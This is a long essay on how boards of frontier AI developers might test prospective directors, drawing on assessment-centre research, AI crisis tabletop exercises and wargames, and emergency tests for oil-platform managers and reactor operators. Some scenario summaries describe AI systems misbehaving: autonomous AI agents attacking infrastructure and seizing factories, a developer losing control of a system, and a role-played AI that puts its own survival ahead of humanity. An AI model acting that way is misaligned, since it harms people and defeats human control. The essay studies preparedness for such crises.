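Designers start with a job analysis, which, like the scoring scales for interviews, relies on people who know the job. *Best practice guidelines for the use of the assessment centre method* (Meiring and Buckett, 2016) describes the aim as finding what separates effective from less effective people in the post. For the board of a frontier developer, designers could interview current and former directors, company secretaries and the safety staff who present to the board. Few people have held these roles, and some would be reluctant to describe their worst meetings.

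The designers use this analysis to choose the qualities to rate, which practitioners call competencies and researchers call dimensions. Meiring and Buckett suggest six to eight for selection, because assessors cannot rate many more properly. Each quality needs a definition based on observable behaviour. "Integrity" is too vague, but an assessor can see whether a candidate asks for the evidence behind a claim before accepting it. The designers then draw up a grid showing which exercise will test which quality.

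The guidelines require at least two exercises in most cases, and candidates must produce their own responses, so a multiple-choice test about a boardroom dilemma does not count. Designers also need to include cues that give candidates a reason to show the behaviour. If the exercise measures willingness to challenge, for example, an actor might remark that the testers always want more time. A candidate who does not question this has had a fair chance to object. Designers then try out the exercises on people similar to the candidates, who may miss cues that seemed obvious to the designers.

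Assessors need training too. *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022), a study of 2,917 British police officers seeking promotion, describes a good example. The assessors had one day of training for every exercise they would score. They learned about common mistakes, such as letting one strong impression colour every rating, and then all rated the same mock candidate and compared their scores. This comparison, known as frame-of-reference training, is meant to give assessors a shared idea of what a 2 or a 4 looks like.

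During most of the police exercises, two assessors watched each candidate and took notes. After the exercise, they rated each quality from 1 to 5 and then agreed on a score. Assessors did not rate anyone they knew, and no candidate met the same assessor twice. Employers can combine the scores by averaging them or by having the assessors discuss each candidate at the end. As with interview panels, assessors should write down their own ratings before any discussion.

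The police could use supervisors from one or two ranks above the candidates as assessors, but no one outranks a board. A frontier developer would probably have to recruit retired chairs or former regulators, along with someone who understands model testing. The company's own chief executive should not be an assessor, because the assessors need to find out, among other things, whether the candidate would stand up to that person.

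### Four exercises and their board-level versions

In an **in-tray exercise**, the candidate takes over an imaginary job and has an hour or two to work through letters, emails and reports, deciding what is urgent, what can wait and what to pass to someone else. The board-level version uses a pack of papers for a meeting the next day. The pack might have 120 pages covering six agenda items, with a reassuring summary that the appendix does not fully support. The candidate writes down what they would ask, whom they would ring before the meeting and which item needs the most time.

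This exercise tests patient reading, which assessors cannot observe in an interview, and they seem able to mark such work fairly evenly. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* reports that, in a test of managers, overall differences between candidates accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, while differences in raters' severity accounted for 3%. The designers would have to decide whether to allow AI tools. Real directors may well use them to summarise papers, but if a candidate gives the whole pack to a model, assessors have little to rate except how the candidate chooses to use its answer.

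In an **analysis and presentation** exercise, the candidate studies a file, recommends a decision and answers questions. A middle manager might recommend which of two branches to close. A prospective director could advise fellow board members on an acquisition, or on an unclear finding about an AI model's dangerous capabilities. Halfway through the questions, the panel can disclose a fact that weakens the recommendation, much as an interviewer can change the facts of a hypothetical question. Assessors may rate a candidate who speaks well but has misread the data higher than one who hesitates because the data are ambiguous.

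In a **role-play**, the candidate deals with a person played by an actor. In exercises for managers, this is often an employee whose work has slipped. At board level, the actor could play a chief executive who rings the evening before a vote, hoping to settle the matter in advance. The actor is friendly at first, then mentions that the other directors are comfortable, and finally becomes irritated. Assessors note whether the candidate promises a vote before seeing the evidence, and whether they can refuse without starting a quarrel. The actor has to give every candidate the same lines in the same order, or the scores will partly reflect the actor's mood. Even a good actor cannot reproduce the whole situation, because the candidate will not have to keep working with this chief executive afterwards.

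The usual **group discussion** brings together about six candidates without a chair and asks them to agree on something, such as how to divide a budget. The board-level version is a simulated board meeting, and it is fairer to fill the other seats with trained role-players, who give every candidate the same opposition, than with other candidates. Candidates assessed together would affect one another's scores, since a thoughtful person can look passive beside two loud ones. A company filling one seat may also have only three finalists, and they might not want each other to know they had applied. Role-players cost more, but they let the designers arrange for the candidate to be the only doubter at the table.

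### Why ratings follow the exercise

Suppose assessors rate several hundred candidates on two qualities, use of evidence and willingness to challenge, in both the board-pack exercise and the role-play. They then calculate the correlations between the four sets of ratings. The correlations below are made up, but they follow the pattern that researchers usually find.

| | Evidence, board pack | Challenge, board pack | Evidence, role-play |
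|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenge, board pack** | 0.62 | | |
| **Evidence, role-play** | 0.28 | 0.22 | |
| **Challenge, role-play** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

In the table, ratings of the same quality in different exercises correlate at only 0.28 for evidence and 0.30 for challenge, while ratings of different qualities within one exercise correlate at 0.62 and 0.66. If the ratings measured two stable qualities, the same-quality correlations should be high. Instead, a candidate's challenge rating in the role-play predicts their evidence rating in that role-play better than it predicts their challenge rating in the board pack exercise.

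Psychologists call this the exercise effect. One noticed it in 1952, and later researchers have found it in many countries, kinds of organisation and levels of seniority. It can make average scores in a candidate's final report misleading. Someone who scores 5 for challenge in a written exercise and 2 when facing the chief executive will average 3.5, which suggests a moderately assertive person. The company would then miss the most useful finding, that this candidate writes sharp questions but does not press them in person.

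Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the method has failed because assessors who have to watch, take notes and rate several qualities may form a single impression of how the exercise went and base every rating on it. If that were the main cause, better-designed assessment centres should remove the effect. But Dewberry reports that it has persisted despite attempts to reduce the load on assessors, train them better and have them agree on ratings only after all the exercises.

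On the other view, the ratings are broadly right, and people behave differently in different situations. Someone who talks constantly at parties may be silent at a funeral, and an observer at each could describe that person accurately. In 2008 the psychologist Charles Lance proposed that assessment centres stop rating general qualities and instead score how well candidates handle particular situations. Almost all the experts who published replies disagreed. Some blamed the exercise effect on poorly run assessment centres or badly chosen qualities, and others thought single ratings were too crude to measure a quality.

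### What the variance studies found

Newer studies use generalizability theory, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in candidates' scores comes from each source. Dewberry reviews four of these studies, covering about 4,400 people: shop and customer-service applicants in New Zealand, government staff in the United States and South-East Asia, and the British police officers. The shares of variation below are for the scores employers normally use, which average a candidate's ratings on each quality across the exercises.

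| Source of the differences | Share | What it would mean for a board candidate |
|---|---|---|
| General performance | 32–53% | Does well at everything |
| Exercise | 23–36% | Handles the board pack better than the chief executive |
| A quality within one exercise | 2–15% (three studies) | Is especially good at challenging, but only in the role-play |
| A quality across exercises | 1–2% | Is especially good at challenging wherever the need arises |
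| Error | 11–32% | Scored higher or lower by chance or because of the assessors |

The fourth row shows what most employers believe they are paying for, and its value is close to zero. All four assessment centres trained their assessors in a shared standard, and one gave each assessor 32 hours of training. At that centre, a single assessor's ratings had a reliability of 0.76, which rose to 0.87 with two assessors, so disagreement between assessors cannot explain much of the problem.

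Jackson and colleagues found that when they treated differences between exercises as error, as anyone who wants to measure a stable quality must, the average reliability of the police scores was only 0.38, well below the 0.80 they regarded as acceptable. When they counted those differences as real information about the candidate, it was 0.91. Adding the ratings of separate qualities to the exercise scores changed reliability by no more than 0.01.

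The officers' scores came from one set of exercises on one occasion, so the 0.91 doesn't show that an officer who did well in one role-play would do equally well in another, or in the same one a month later. It also doesn't settle the argument about causes, because two assessors who share the same overall impression of a performance can agree closely on every rating even if they have missed real differences between the candidate's judgement and their courage.

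Some researchers still defend rating candidates' qualities. In *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues grouped narrow qualities into a few broad ones and found that these explained some of the variation in scores and helped predict outcomes at work. But exercises accounted for 41% of the variation on average, and the broad qualities for 13%. Jackson and colleagues object that grouping the narrow ratings cannot make them measure separate qualities if they did not already do so, and that something else in the scores may explain the prediction.

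Duncan Jackson was the lead researcher on three of the four studies in Dewberry's review, and Dewberry worked on two of them, so a larger analysis by a different team is valuable. In *What do assessment center ratings reflect?*, Ingold, Heimann and colleagues (2026) combined 19 samples, totalling 4,963 candidates. They too found that general performance and performance in particular exercises mattered most. They gave more weight than Dewberry does to qualities that appear only in certain exercises, and the size of every reliable component varied considerably between assessment centres. Dewberry suspects that some of these exercise-specific qualities come from the assessment centre's design. If assessors rate challenge only in the role-play and the group discussion, a good role-play raises the score for challenge but not for other qualities, even if the candidate was no better at challenging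 than at anything else.

The argument against grading candidates on stable qualities now looks strong, although it would be unwise to apply percentages from police promotion to a board. A company testing directors would do better to report one score for each exercise, based on the tasks within it, than to grade a candidate's "judgement" or "courage". Dewberry concedes that such scores are harder to generalise to other situations. This is a drawback for AI companies, because a candidate who interprets an unclear test result well may still give way to a chief executive who wants to launch. The company would therefore need at least one exercise for each situation, and preferably two.

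### Directors and simulated board meetings

Employers now use assessment centres mostly to select graduates, supervisors and managers, according to Dewberry. It is uncertain how many companies use them for non-executive directors. Some boards do test a future chair. Paul Flowers took psychometric tests at the Co-operative Bank, but those were not work-like exercises. There is also less evidence for higher ranks. The police study included 1,533 candidates at the rank of constable but only 34 at the rank of superintendent.

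Companies also often have to persuade the people they want to join their boards. A former minister or chief executive may resent spending a day under observation, and some would refuse. A company could make the exercises more acceptable by giving every finalist the same ones and explaining that they resemble the job, which consists largely of reading papers and disagreeing with people.

In a recent experiment that more closely resembled a board meeting, researchers from the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave six boards of human executives and one of AI chatbots the same business problem and agenda. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes a two-hour meeting with a transcript. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated each board under eight headings: quality of decisions, practicality of decisions, use of facts, depth of discussion, collective learning, participation, fairness of the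 process and the chair's performance.

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything, but it was weaker at building trust and showing empathy. Assessors found that the human boards kept discussing options without settling on a strategy, had engaged little with the papers and rarely turned their plans into targets. The AI board cited figures from the documents and resolved discrepancies between them as it went. INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, explains that the chatbots ran the meeting by themselves, following standard board procedure and using a structured memory.

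The human experts largely agreed with the AI assessors, so the result does not just reflect AI's preference for its own style. But there was only one AI board, and a well-organised discussion can still end in a bad decision. Several of the headings also give credit for things that language models do easily, such as citing figures and listing next steps. The executives had no company at stake, so they may have neglected the papers more than they would before a real meeting, although anyone who has sat on a board will probably recognise the neglect.

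The main drawback for choosing directors is that the scores were for whole boards. Even participation was scored for the group, and only the chair had a separate heading. Panalba, a well-known role-play in which a board decides whether to keep selling a harmful drug, has the same drawback because its usual result is the group's decision. If a board reaches a good decision because one member insisted on it, the rest get the same score even if they said nothing useful.

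To rate one person, assessors would have to keep the rest of the meeting the same for every candidate. Trained role-players would take the other seats, and the designers would decide in advance when each fact comes out and when the chair tries to move on. The assessors could then score how the candidate responds at those moments, for instance whether they notice that a figure has changed since the last paper and whether they ask about it again after getting a vague answer.

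## Tabletop exercises and wargames about AI crises

In tabletop exercises and wargames, the participants are usually all real players who make their own decisions, whereas in a simulated board meeting used to rate one candidate, assessors script everyone else. Having real players makes the discussion more like a real crisis, but it also makes it harder to tell what any one person contributed. Many organisations now run such exercises about AI, sometimes with senior officials or company executives, and nearly all do so to understand a possible crisis or prepare people for it. Assessors would have to change the design to find out which participants would handle a crisis well.

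### How an exercise runs

Organisers start with a purpose, since the rest of the design depends on it. RAND, an American research organisation, created its Day After AGI exercises to find out what the US government would need in a crisis caused by very advanced AI, not to rank the participants. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person.) The researchers wanted to know which questions officials would struggle with, which tools they would wish they had, and which plans should already exist.

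The organisers then write a scenario. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe one called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times. A cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players should assume that little else has changed, which avoids a long argument about what the future will be like.

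Ten to 16 people play the president's most senior security advisers. Each speaks for an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. An expert briefs the group and answers questions. The players then discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared and agree on advice for the president.

The organisers then introduce an inject, a new piece of information that they have held back. A week has passed in the scenario, and players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. A good inject makes players reconsider something they have already said. Here, anyone who wanted to mobilise against China in the first round now needs China's help to shut down networks.

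After each round, someone has to decide what the players' choices lead to, a step wargamers call adjudication. This takes little effort in Robot Insurgency, because RAND wrote the second round in advance and it is the same whatever the group recommends. In the closing review, the facilitator asks players what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the attack. Analysts later compare the notes from several sessions.

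The exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. This format suits busy people, but unlike an in-tray exercise, it does not test careful reading.

### Where a wargame differs

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a wargame about AI that a group of academics has been refining since 2019. Two teams play governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or China's Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team invents up to two actions, such as bribing a rival's researchers or proposing a treaty, and decides which AI advances to work on. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own choices secret.

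The facilitator then works out the combined result of these choices, often by rolling dice. A team that has led the race for most of the game may learn on the last turn that a rival has stolen its research. When several teams finish an extremely advanced AI system at the same time, each rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise because they classify games largely by length and complexity. The simplest kind is a decision game, in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a situation. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. But Intelligence Rising has opponents whose choices matter, which is the main difference between a wargame and a guided discussion.

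A tabletop exercise with fixed injects makes it easier to compare people, because every group gets the same facts in the same order. In a wargame, an assessor can watch players deal with the consequences of their own decisions, for example when a competitor rushes out a copy of the model they have just launched. But after two or three turns, each group is in a different crisis, and one group may have had a much easier time than another.

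### Exercises with players as government officials

By autumn 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, according to RAND researcher Girven, who describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In most of the published scenarios, the players are government officials and the AI companies exist only in the story. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims that it already has AGI and asks the US government for help. A common theme across six sessions was that officials needed a credible way to check such a claim.

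In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario called Viral Uplift ten times, with 119 participants in all. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological weapons or only made them somewhat easier to build. They also had to choose between restricting AI models and going after the people most likely to misuse them. They wanted better surveillance for new diseases more than any other capability.

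In Robot Insurgency, the advice depended on whom the players blamed for the attack. An attack by China would have called for a military response, while an attack by terrorists would have called for a broad coalition that included China. The players also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. A director faced with an unclear finding about a model could likewise look for action that would be right whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

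RAND's European exercises come closer to a director's position. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded and publicly supported. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

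The ministers could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them, much as directors rely on management. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that their support for it had been a mistake. Directors who have approved a company's strategy for years may find it equally awkward to stop the product the strategy was meant to deliver. The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

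*Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran at a symposium in Washington. Participants received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of an AI system, then signs of foreign interference, and then indications that China might have achieved AGI. They had to decide how far to trust the reports and what response would be proportionate. The institute lists roles for American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and for foreign actors. It doesn't mention anyone playing a director or executive at the developer, who would have had better evidence and a more immediate decision to make.

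### Exercises with players as company leaders

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record of people role-playing as AI companies. Gruetzemacher and two other facilitators reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had eight to 12 participants, in teams of two or three. In at least ten games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or AI governance, and four games were for staff of AI companies. Others involved students, think tanks or insurers.

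Company teams usually told governments how important safety was, but gave it less attention in their own research until late in the game. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. In some games players paused development earlier, which often led to a better ending.

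The game is limited evidence that people who worry about AI risk will launch anyway once they run a company. Its victory conditions may partly explain the result, since a team that waits on the final turn gives up its chance to win. The evidence also consists largely of recollections by facilitators who had helped design the game and had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Still, the result hardly varied over four years, so it deserves some weight as a warning about how racing affects groups.

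The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs another wargame. The group used about 25 tabletop exercises to develop *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with a dozen players, including a US president, the president's chief of staff and a single person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI system. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and the result required Adler to put its survival ahead of humanity's interests. Adler does not mention a player in the role of a company leader, but players have represented the leading AI companies in other sessions.

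RAND has also written a scenario in which players are business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to advise companies. They recommend that frontier developers have a formal route for passing warnings upwards and document their case that a system is safe. They do not report whether any individual player used such a route when doing so would have been uncomfortable.

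Company directors have begun to hold their own exercises. Brown (2026), a security adviser at Microsoft who also sits on company boards, recommends in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* that boards use them to test when staff must report a problem upwards, how committees decide and whether the paperwork would withstand later scrutiny. Brown warns that ambiguous AI failures may otherwise escape attention. The New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) has held such a workshop. According to NACD's *Crisis Communications and Board Counsel in the Age of AI*, participants acted as a single board, then discussed the consequences of what they had done or failed to do.

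Executives at frontier developers hold exercises too. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. It therefore covers the aftermath of a disaster, whereas a board ruling on a doubtful model can still prevent one.

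None of these organisers has published scores for individual players. The table shows who played company leaders and what the organisers reported instead.

| Exercise | Who played company leaders | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, government scenarios | Nobody | Questions, capabilities and plans that came up in discussion |
| RAND, business scenario | People in roles as business leaders | Advice for companies in general |
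| RAND, Europe | Nobody | Issues that dominated the three sessions |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Nobody named | General lessons about responding to a crisis |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams of two or three, from students to AI company staff | Teams' actions and patterns across games |
| AI Futures Project | Individual players in some sessions | Accounts by players, and a published scenario |
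| NACD New York | All participants, as one board | A short description of the workshop |

### What one player's conduct can reveal

Suppose a board candidate once argued in an AI wargame for launching a doubtful model, and disaster followed in the game. Before holding this against the candidate, the company would have to work out how much of it was the candidate's own doing.

A player's behavior may owe a good deal to the role. Adler's character was selfish because of a dice roll, and a player who had made it generous would have played it badly. The same problem is less obvious in Intelligence Rising, where at least one player or team became a champion of AI safety in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a player's own convictions or a team's cynical attempt to gain influence, and an observer would hear the same speeches in either case.

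People also vary in how well they play a role. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Directors have little use for acting ability, so a test for the board should let candidates play a director with their own knowledge and views. RAND already lets some groups draw on their own experience instead of playing officials.

How capable a player seems also depends on who else is playing. Across RAND's four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, but they were unevenly spread. All 11 members of one group were officials, while another group had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. A former deputy secretary might dominate the second group but seem unremarkable in the first. Also, if the first speaker points out that the testers ran out of time, another player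 who noticed the same thing has nothing left to add, and an assessor may wrongly conclude that they missed it.

Some scenarios suit certain people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players with technical backgrounds tended to focus on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A biologist would probably seem more perceptive in Viral Uplift than in Robot Insurgency. As with assessment centre exercises, a good performance in one scenario is weak evidence of how someone will perform in another.

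A player's results also depend on the facilitators' rulings. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had to make many decisions on the spot, and they differed over questions such as how to resolve a government's attempt to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system was. One facilitator might let a player's request for an outside safety review succeed at once, while another might rule that the reviewers need six months. Dice rolls also affect the outcome, so a team that launches recklessly can do better than a careful one. Assessors should therefore judge a decision by what the player knew when making it.

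Facilitators can also give too much help. In Intelligence Rising, they reminded deploying teams that they could wait. The reminder made the teams' refusal to wait more striking, but it also meant nobody could tell which players would have thought of waiting unprompted.

Changing the roles between sessions helps to separate some of these influences. Suppose Anna plays the chair of a safety committee and Ben plays the finance chief. Assessors score how well each presses the testers' doubts, giving Anna 5 and Ben 2. Anna and Ben then swap roles in a second, equally difficult scenario, and Anna gets 3 while Ben gets 4. Anna's average is 4 and Ben's is 3. Of the three points between them in the first session, two came from the roles and one from the people. Two sessions are too few to tell whether that one point was luck.

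Even then, Anna and Ben have only played with each other, and Ben may be quiet because Anna interrupts. Organisers could move players between groups so that each works with many colleagues, but this takes more participants and more time. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each, so four games per candidate would fill two long days.

### Wargames as a source of data

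Researchers have started to run wargames as experiments, with many groups and controlled differences between them. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan and had to recommend whether and how the navy should use an AI-controlled weapon. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese sailors.

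The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as accurate or inaccurate and the crew as well or poorly trained. In the second round, China either tried to escalate the conflict or wanted to keep things as they were. China's attitude had a measurable effect on what the human teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not.

This method can show how a scenario affects decisions because it assigns versions of the scenario to teams at random. A company could use it to check whether a test measures what it should. If prospective directors made the same decision whether the evidence of danger was strong or weak, the exercise would be measuring their general caution or boldness. But Lamparth and colleagues recorded decisions by team, so the 214 people produced only 48 sets of answers. Like INSEAD's scores for whole boards, these are of little help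 in rating individuals.

Lamparth and colleagues also had language models simulate whole teams in the same scenario. They counted how often teams chose each of 21 possible actions. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the human frequencies on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated discussions were poor, and the players agreed with one another far too readily. Giving some simulated players extreme characters, such as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the results.

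If AI systems could play the other directors convincingly, every candidate could face the same colleagues, and organisers would need fewer people and less time. The 2024 results suggest that the chief executive and the sceptical scientist would have ended up agreeing if the models in that study had played them. The models available in December 2026 are far more capable and may do much better. A company could test a model beforehand by having it play two opposite characters in the same meeting and seeing whether an observer can tell them apart.

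### Learning and grading

People usually learn most from an exercise when it is safe to be wrong. A director may admit to not knowing what an uplift trial is, or propose something foolish to see where it leads. In the review at the end, the group can discuss why it ignored a warning without anyone losing their position over it. Organisers often encourage people to speak openly by promising not to reveal who said what.

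A pass mark gives participants a reason to protect themselves. They may stop asking basic questions, recommend whatever seems safest and make sure the assessors hear them speak. A player who agrees with a colleague may invent an objection to earn points for independence. Serving directors might also hesitate to point out a weakness in their own company's procedures, even though the company needs to hear about it.

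Organisers also have to run a graded exercise differently. A good facilitator normally helps a group that is stuck and draws out its quieter members, but in a graded exercise this help would spoil the comparison between candidates. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible in an exercise meant for learning, but would be unfair to candidates competing for the same seat in different sessions. RAND also publishes its scenarios so that others can learn from them, but a test scenario has to stay secret because a candidate who already knew that rogue AI agents were behind the attack would appear to have worked it out in the first round.

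Still, there are good reasons to grade directors on these exercises. Attendance alone is poor evidence of learning, and a director can sit through an excellent exercise without saying a word. Some other jobs require people to pass a simulated emergency before they may work. Wargamers also recognise a kind of game for judging players' actions against a standard, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an evaluation game. Being judged may even make an exercise more realistic, since directors also worry about how their real decisions will look.

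Colleagues will judge one another even in an ungraded exercise. A chair who saw a candidate panic is unlikely to forget it when the board votes on the appointment. A written scale and trained assessors would at least make this judgement more consistent and give the candidate a rating to challenge. But if the company had promised that nothing was at stake, using the exercise to assess candidates would be a breach of trust, and people would be more guarded next time.

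The simplest solution is to separate training from assessment. Candidates could first play an ungraded practice session to learn the format, with no assessors present. Assessors would then tell them exactly what they were looking for and grade them in sessions with different scenarios. A company that wants to improve its existing board could keep its annual exercise ungraded. If it needs a score, it could rate the board as a whole, which avoids having to work out who deserves the credit.

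When assessing individual candidates, running several sessions with rotated roles would reduce the influence of luck and of which role each candidate is given. The organisers should write the injects and likely rulings in advance. The facilitator should not also be an assessor, because facilitators will tend to favour whoever made it easier to keep the discussion moving.

Having players write down their decisions privately is probably the most useful change, and it requires almost no extra resources. After each inject (a new development in the scenario), and before anyone speaks, players take five minutes to write down what they think is happening, what they would do and what would change their minds. The group then discusses and decides. Afterwards, each player privately writes down whether they still agree with their first answer, and why.

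Assessors can compare these notes with what each person said aloud. Someone who wrote "delay the launch, the trial was too small" and then kept quiet has reasoned well but failed to act on it. Someone who wrote "approve" and changed their mind after a colleague explained the testers' doubts has responded to evidence. A third person might change their mind just as quickly but explain only that everyone else seemed confident. The second and third people could look identical in the discussion. Assessors can also use the notes to credit a player who spotted a problem that someone else raised first.

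Writing down their answers first may make people defend them more stubbornly, or speak up more than they would in a real board meeting, where nobody collects written opinions beforehand. Assessors could skip the first set of notes in one session and see whether a candidate who had been outspoken goes quiet.

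## Jobs that require passing a simulated emergency

In several dangerous jobs, nobody takes charge until assessors have watched them handle a simulated emergency. Managers of offshore oil platforms, nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots all take such tests repeatedly throughout their careers. For a few years the US Army also assessed officers before giving them command of a battalion, though it focused more on their judgment and character than on how they would handle an emergency. These jobs differ a good deal from a directorship, but their assessors have had to solve some of the problems that also arise in testing directors, such as how to grade one member of a team.

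### Managers of offshore oil platforms

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Each platform has an offshore installation manager, who runs it day to day and takes command in an emergency. Piper Alpha's manager never ordered an evacuation, and many of the crew died in the accommodation block while waiting for instructions. According to the press-release service Newswise, a public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen concluded that the manager was overwhelmed and lacked proper training, and that the manager's inaction added to the deaths.

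The inquiry also criticised the managers of two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, who kept producing after they learned of the fire. The platforms' pipelines were connected to Piper Alpha's and helped feed the fire. These two managers were in a position more like a director's, because they were in no danger themselves, their information was incomplete, and an unnecessary shutdown would have been expensive.

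The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, then paid the psychologist Rhona Flin to study how companies chose and trained platform managers. HSE's *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management* drew on a survey of 38 companies. Slaven and Flin (1994), in *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, found that companies relied mainly on past performance, appraisal reports and managers' recommendations rather than interview panels or assessment centres. They called this lack of formal assessment surprising. Someone can run a platform well for ten years without facing a disaster, so a good record is little evidence of how they would behave in one.

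OPITO, the industry's skills body, now sets a standard test for offshore installation managers (OIMs), called *OIM Controlling Emergencies*. The employer first confirms that the candidate knows the platform and is ready. The candidate must then deal successfully with three simulated emergencies in at most four attempts. 3t Training Services' *OPITO Offshore Installation Manager (OIM) Controlling Emergencies Competence Assessment* describes a two-day version in a simulator that copies the main features of the candidate's own platform.

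AskHRD's *OIM Controlling Emergencies Assessment*, a training provider's course page, lists the three emergencies: one a competent manager can readily control, one that could escalate, and one that nobody can control and that ends in a full evacuation. A candidate therefore cannot pass by always fighting the fire or always abandoning the platform. Assessors also rate how candidates deal with stress in themselves and others. Under UK Standards' *Controlling emergencies*, for example, a manager should move distressed people away from critical tasks.

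Oil & Gas UK's *Industry Guidelines for the Management of Competence and Training in Emergency Response* (2010) recommend a team of assessors that includes a qualified assessor and someone who knows the platform and its hazards, ideally one of its former managers. A line manager who needs the candidate for the next trip offshore should not take part. The assessors decide beforehand what the candidate must do at each critical point and where several responses would be acceptable. The simulation should include some events that no procedure covers. Candidates can explain what they did and why before the assessors decide.

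Although the OPITO test has a pass standard, the trade association's guidelines say that competence is "seldom" a matter of pass or fail. The employer has to weigh the simulator result against the candidate's record before deciding on the appointment. Serving managers should join an offshore exercise every year. At least once every three years, an independent observer should also watch them go through an exercise whose content they don't know beforehand.

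It is unclear whether anyone has compared managers' simulator results with their conduct in real emergencies, which are rare. Slaven and Flin thought simulations could provide valuable information about candidates, but only if assessors collected the data rigorously.

### Nuclear reactor operators

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 strongly influenced the American test for reactor operators. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They also misread other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission found serious faults in the operators' training. The simulator they had practised on could not reproduce the accident.

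Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and their operators, then made simulators a standard part of training and testing. Applicants for an operator's licence now take a written exam and an operating test. Part of the operating test takes place in a simulator, normally a replica of the plant's own control room. A crew, usually of three, starts with the simulated plant running normally. Instruments and pumps begin to fail, followed by a serious event such as a large coolant leak.

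NRC examiners watch the whole crew but grade each applicant separately on diagnosing faults, following procedures, working the controls and communicating. Applicants for a senior licence also have to direct the others. Scenario writers identify the critical tasks, which are the actions that safety depends on, and decide how examiners will tell whether the crew has done them. Applicants can reapply two months after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after a third.

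Licensed operators take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. The power company runs these tests and the NRC inspects them. Operators who fail a test stop their licensed work until they have retrained and passed.

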